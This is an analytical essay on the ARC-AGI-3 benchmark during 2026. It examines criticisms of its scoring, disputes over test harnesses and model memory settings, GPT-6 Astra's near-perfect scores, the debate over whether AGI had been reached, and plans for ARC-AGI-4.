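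These failures help explain why success on ARC-AGI-2 did not carry over to ARC-AGI-3. A refinement loop relies on a grid puzzle's worked examples, and a game has none. An agent can test what a key does by pressing it, but it cannot clearly confirm a guess about the goal until the level ends. Even then, a win can seem to confirm a wrong theory, as it did in ka59.

The study has two limitations. GPT-5.5's reasoning was not visible in the normal test, so the Foundation ran the model again in a mode that encouraged explanations. Those explanations may not describe what happened in the scored games. The Foundation also did not analyze the human recordings in the same way. Many people failed these games too and may have made some of the same mistakes.

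### Does the score exaggerate the gap?

Critics objected to the scoring as soon as the test came out. In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 called the contrast between 100% and under 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the Foundation had chosen its statistics to get a striking result. People score 100% by definition, because the baseline is a person who finished the level, and those who gave up don't affect it. Models that finish a level slowly lose most of the credit. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that this scoring also penalizes exploratory moves, although exploration is one of the abilities the test is meant to measure.

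The Foundation says it squares the ratio to discourage brute force and to distinguish near-human play clearly from much worse play. With a plain ratio, an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit, which the Foundation considers too generous. It uses the median finisher so that the baseline reflects typical competent play and one exceptional run doesn't set the standard. The human baseline comes from first attempts, so it includes the moves people made while finding out how the game works.

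These choices are reasonable for judging whether an agent has reached human level, but less suitable for measuring how far away it is. The squaring and the extra weight on late levels make the score most informative near the top and push lower scores towards zero. In ar25, for example, Opus 4.7 completed the first of eight levels, which is worth 2.8% of the game's score at human speed. It scored 0.15%, which implies that it used more than four times as many actions as a human. Someone who saw only the 0.15% might not realise that it had completed a level.

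There is a limit to how much the formula can lower a model's score, because the Foundation saves money by stopping a model once it has used five times the human baseline on a level. Any level a model finishes therefore scores at least (1/5)² = 4%, so the weighted share of levels it completed is at most 25 times its score. That maximum is 12.5% for Opus 4.6, which has the highest of the April scores, and about 11% for GPT-5.5. If the Foundation had kept the efficiency ratio but not squared it, Opus 4.6 would have scored at most 2.5%.

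The corresponding human figure is much higher. Ten people played each of five public games, and their weighted share of completed levels averages about 67%. That is an upper limit on their RHAE scores, and it fits momom2's rough estimate that an average person would score between 40% and 80%. The comparison is imperfect because the models' scores come from the harder, unpublished games. But even on the assumptions most favourable to the models, the people completed more than five times as much, so the scoring method can greatly widen the gap but can't account for all of it.

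The models were probably well below these upper limits. The ARC Prize Foundation later reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. If that was already true in early 2026, most of the missing points came from levels the models never finished.

The cut-off is a more serious problem than the squaring because it also stops a model from playing later levels. A model that was slow to understand level 2 might have played levels 3 to 6 well if it had been allowed to continue. We can't tell from the scores how often this happened. The Foundation says the cut-off makes a negligible difference, since a level that takes more than five times the human number of actions would earn less than 4% anyway, but that accounts only for the level where the model was stopped.

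### Does AGI have to pass this test?

Some researchers would not have changed their minds about AGI even if the scoring had been perfect. In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson's summary in an article for the university, they hold that general intelligence requires breadth across many domains and real competence within them, but not perfection or the ability to do every task, since no human has either. An octopus can control its eight arms independently and people cannot, but nobody thinks this makes people less intelligent.

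The comment appeared before ARC-AGI-3, but two of its claims conflict directly with the test's design. The comment treats efficiency as a possible product of general intelligence, whereas Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning. It also says that autonomy does not add to a system's intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* treats setting one's own goals as part of intelligence and calls it a cornerstone of autonomy.

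According to The Decoder, Chollet replies that the "general" in AGI means being able to solve any new task independently, and that training a system for a very wide range of tasks does not give it this ability. If ordinary people can work out a game without instructions, he argues, an AGI should be able to as well. For Chollet, either AGI is possible and will eventually solve these games, or AI will always need human help with new tasks. This leaves out the view of Chen and colleagues that a system can be generally intelligent and still be bad at some things that people do easily.

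The octopus comparison is a stronger objection to a test of one special skill than to these games, which were meant to have little in common except that the player has to learn them. Dropping the efficiency requirement would not help the models much either, since they left at least seven-eighths of the weighted levels unfinished.

However, many of the human testers also failed to complete a game, so that failure alone can't rule out general intelligence in a system. Chollet's argument has to depend on how little the models achieved across all the games. In the five public games with exactly ten players, people completed at least one level in 43 of 50 attempts.

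All 135 games also share a format. Each turn, the model receives large grids of coded cells, and it has to keep track of what it has learned over hundreds of moves, whereas a person sees a picture and remembers what happened. A model that had trouble reading the grids or keeping track of a long game could fail at nearly all the games, even if it could learn new rules. The launch scores could reflect either that kind of weakness or a general inability to learn.

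## How ARC-AGI-3 was beaten, and the dispute over test conditions (July to December 2026)

Retesting the same model with a better memory is one way to tell a weak memory from an inability to learn. OpenAI did this in July 2026, and its model's score on the public games nearly tripled. In September, a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, received official scores on the semi-private games of 99.9% with the better memory and 62.7% without it.

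### The rule against special harnesses

The software around a model, called a harness, controls what the model sees, what it remembers and which tools it has. At launch the Foundation wanted official scores to come from a minimal harness, because someone who has studied the games can build part of the solution into the software. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that one handmade harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. A harness that made the model better at learning new games in general would probably have helped at least a little with the second game too.

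The Foundation was also thinking of the earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder attributed their saturation largely to software built around the models.

Some special harnesses contain no answers to particular games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one, called Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It has the model decide which parts of the screen are objects, write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan moves by running it. This is a refinement loop that uses the model's own past moves as worked examples, which the game doesn't provide.

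With Schema, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.33% in the official harness. The higher score is somewhat inflated, because Schema's developers reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. But the reruns could hardly explain most of the 82-point difference. The model could do much more when Schema made it check its guesses, as with Greenblatt's Python programs for ARC-AGI-1.

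### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI was puzzled that Sol, which had proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture and finished a Pokémon game, scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed the low score on two features of the official harness.

After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but without that reasoning it had to work out the game afresh every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 screens fit, and a model could lose its record of the first level while playing the second.

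OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and use what the company calls compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. With both settings on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimated from the Foundation's recordings that the average human tester would score 48%, so Sol went from about a quarter of that score to about four-fifths of it.

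Much of Sol's apparent inability to learn was forgetting, which may also explain some earlier failures. GPT-5.5 correctly described the mirror effect in ar25 and then went back to suggesting Tetris, as a player might if it kept losing its own conclusions. But OpenAI's published comparison covers only Sol, and the launch models may have had other problems too.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the two scores come from different sets of games. The article says Opus 5 quadrupled the record, which had been Sol's 7.8%, so the 30.2% must come from the harder semi-private games. If the two settings improved Sol's score by the same proportion on those games, it would score about 22%, still below Opus 5.

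Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses that developers build for the test or that contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer can use and that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. That rule would exclude Schema and allow both of OpenAI's settings, regardless of how much any of them raises the score. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable if the Foundation reports the settings and costs clearly.

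### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The Foundation published Astra's results on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched the model. It had tested Astra under two conditions. In the first, which it now calls the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the visible notes it writes. The second, the Provider Adapter, uses the model maker's own memory features. For Astra, these are the two features OpenAI had tested in July.

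The table compares these results with Sol's and with the scores Faisal reported in December. Sol's 38.3% comes from OpenAI's version of the set-up, and the other figures in the last column come from the Provider Adapter.

| Model | Games | Standard harness | With the maker's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | semi-private | 7.8% | – |
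| GPT-6 Astra (September) | semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | semi-private | 81.2% | – |

When Astra launched, a comparison of its 99.9% score with Sol's 7.8% spread widely. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the two scores come from different test conditions, and admits that The Next Web's own launch coverage made the same comparison. Under the condition used for Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%.

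Constantin's title goes too far in the other direction. With similar memory features, Sol had scored only 38.3%, even on the easier public games. Without them, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol. The model and the harness both made a large difference, and neither alone produced 99.9%.

Constantin's stronger point is that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Across all effort settings, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter and between 17.5% and 62.7% in the Standard harness.

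The 96.7% is odd if the adapter helps mainly by preserving hidden reasoning, since a model with reasoning switched off should have little to preserve. Perhaps most of the gain comes from better handling of long histories, or perhaps the "none" setting does not turn off everything the adapter carries forward. Running Astra with one adapter feature at a time would help settle this.

Astra's best run with the Provider Adapter also cost less than its best run in the Standard harness ($18,817 versus $26,098). ARC Prize found that the adapter roughly halved the number of tokens used on the games that Astra solved in both conditions.

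### Which condition is fairer

The Foundation now reports results under both conditions. It keeps the Standard harness because using the same interface for everyone makes companies' results comparable, and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness, deciding for itself what to write down.

The Provider Adapter is the better choice for comparing AI with people. The human testers had no notepad, but they remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A person who forgot every thought after each move, except for a few written notes, would find the games much harder. The Foundation never tested people under those conditions, so it has no human baseline that directly matches the Standard harness. The adapter's disadvantage is that outsiders can't read the reasoning state it preserves, so they can't check what the model carries from one move to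 the next.

The test conditions also affect comparisons between companies. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon are 2.5 points apart with their makers' features and 20 points apart without them. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the minimal interface may handicap them more than it handicaps models that other companies trained differently. At this level, the Standard harness probably measures how well a model writes notes to itself more than how well it learns games, the ability the Foundation set out to test.

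In July, The Algorithmic Bridge projected, half-mockingly, that ARC-AGI-3 would be saturated by the end of the year. With the Provider Adapter, saturation took about two months. The benchmark still hasn't been saturated in the Standard harness, where the best score remains Fable 5.2's 81.2%.

The Foundation's Kaggle contest, where teams do build systems specially for the games, also produced high scores. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, the winner of the 2025 preview, also won the 2026 contest, with 72.56%. Its system is open source and runs offline. No one has claimed the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3. Memory mattered here too. The winning entry in the contest for papers, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, gives a model a complete record of what it saw and did and lets it search that record with code.

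### How Astra played, and a failed forecast

The models that the Foundation studied in May often noticed what an action did without working out what it was for. Astra's notes show that it worked out both. In the game s5i5, it invented a compact notation. One line gave the current level and the lengths of several coloured mechanisms, a second gave the point on the screen that controlled each mechanism, and a third listed the changes to make, in order.

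ARC Prize also tested Astra in a separate harness where it could run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. Schema's developers had designed their harness to make models work this way. Astra wrote its own set of tools for each game, and even without code it kept a rough version of the rules in its notes.

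The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, felt vindicated by the notation. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive but thought the main question was how robust this ability is. He expected plenty of problems on open-ended real-world tasks, which, unlike games, may lack a clear signal of success.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level. The baseline leaves out players who gave up, so the comparison is with a typical successful player rather than the average tester.

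ARC Prize admits that before the launch it expected action efficiency to keep separating humans from AI, because a model might solve a game but need far more exploration to do it. Brute-force programs still need that extra exploration, but leading models don't once they have understood a game.

This failed forecast matters more than the 99.9%. Counting moves was supposed to expose skill that came only from practice, since a system with only that kind of skill would learn slowly in a game it had never seen. Astra learned faster than people. Its training may have included many similar games, which would reduce what it had to discover in each new one, but human players also bring years of experience with games and screens. The result removes the most direct evidence that Astra lacks human learning efficiency in Chollet's full sense, though it doesn't show that Astra has it.

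Astra still costs more per game than a person. The semi-private set has 55 games, so the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. The Foundation paid its testers about $13 per game, plus $5 for each one they completed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes true intelligence as solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources", and people are still ahead by that measure. But prices can fall quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-2. They also reflect wages and the cost of computer chips as well as intelligence.

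### Who said it was AGI

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, stated that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The company did not officially call it AGI, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (Horne, 2026). *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at a briefing that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era."

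Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes Brockman more fully. He expected people to look back in a few years and say that AGI was created "about this time, and I think it might be about this model". He particularly stressed Astra's ability to use a computer to fill in forms and work through spreadsheets. He also boasted about the ARC-AGI-3 score, but his case, like Cowen's for o3, was not only about a puzzle test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

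The Foundation called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" and a step change in what leading models can do. But it wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have a narrow format, predictable mechanics and fixed goals, unlike the open-ended real world. Chollet reviewed the Foundation's post before publication.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of AGI. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Chollet's criterion for AGI also depends on whether such easy tasks remain. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to asking whether Astra is AGI, saying that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge it against.

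### Have the goalposts moved?

A critic could say that no test result would prove the Foundation wrong. It offered low scores on each test as evidence that AI lacked something essential. When the scores rose, it said that the test could never have shown that AGI had arrived, and began work on another.

The ARC Prize Foundation says it warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturation would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and Chollet had said much the same about ARC-AGI-1. The Foundation presents the series as a way to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. On this account, it has kept the same standard while replacing its tests, because models close the part of the gap that one test measures and a new test is needed to measure what remains.

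This is a good defence against the charge of breaking a promise, but the forecasts were still wrong. The Foundation expected models to remain less efficient than people at exploring new games, but they became more efficient than people within six months of the launch. Anyone who believes that reasoning models lack a basic ability to learn should be less confident after this result, whatever the Foundation wrote about saturation beforehand.

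The defence also depends on keeping to Chollet's criterion about easy tasks. A fourth set of tasks would meet it only if they were hard for AI but easy for most people.

### ARC-AGI-4

The Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas, whereas existing tests require applying known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. In September, ARC Prize also said that future tests might measure recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI.

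Ordinary people find some kinds of invention easy. Children make up games with their own rules, and adults improvise tools from kitchen items. A test built from small inventions like these could still satisfy Chollet's criterion, though it would be difficult to score because an open-ended task has no single right answer. By contrast, very few people can improve an AI system, so failure at recursive self-improvement would not distinguish a machine from an ordinary person.

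The Foundation's formal definition of AGI allows for harder tests, because it requires a system to acquire any skill "a human can", which might include the skills of exceptional inventors. Until now, this definition and the criterion about easy tasks have led to the same kind of test. If ARC-AGI-4 turns out to be hard for most people, the Foundation will have to choose between the two, and choosing the more demanding one would mean raising its standard for AGI after the fact.

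It may also be hard to find a type of invention that AI clearly lacks. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team concluded from 2026 that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once people have formalised them, citing examples such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. But such a proof may well have needed new ideas. The team could reply that mathematicians had already stated the problem and that AI has yet to show it can find good problems of its own, but most people have never found a good mathematical problem either.

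The human results for ARC-AGI-4 will therefore matter as much as the AI scores. The Foundation's old rule, that two people must have solved a task, is weak evidence that the task is easy. If most untrained people can do the new tasks and the best models can't, Chollet's argument will still hold, even though ARC-AGI-3 has been beaten. But if the designers can only make tasks too hard for the models by making them too hard for most people, that will be evidence for AGI by Chollet's own criterion, however low the models score.
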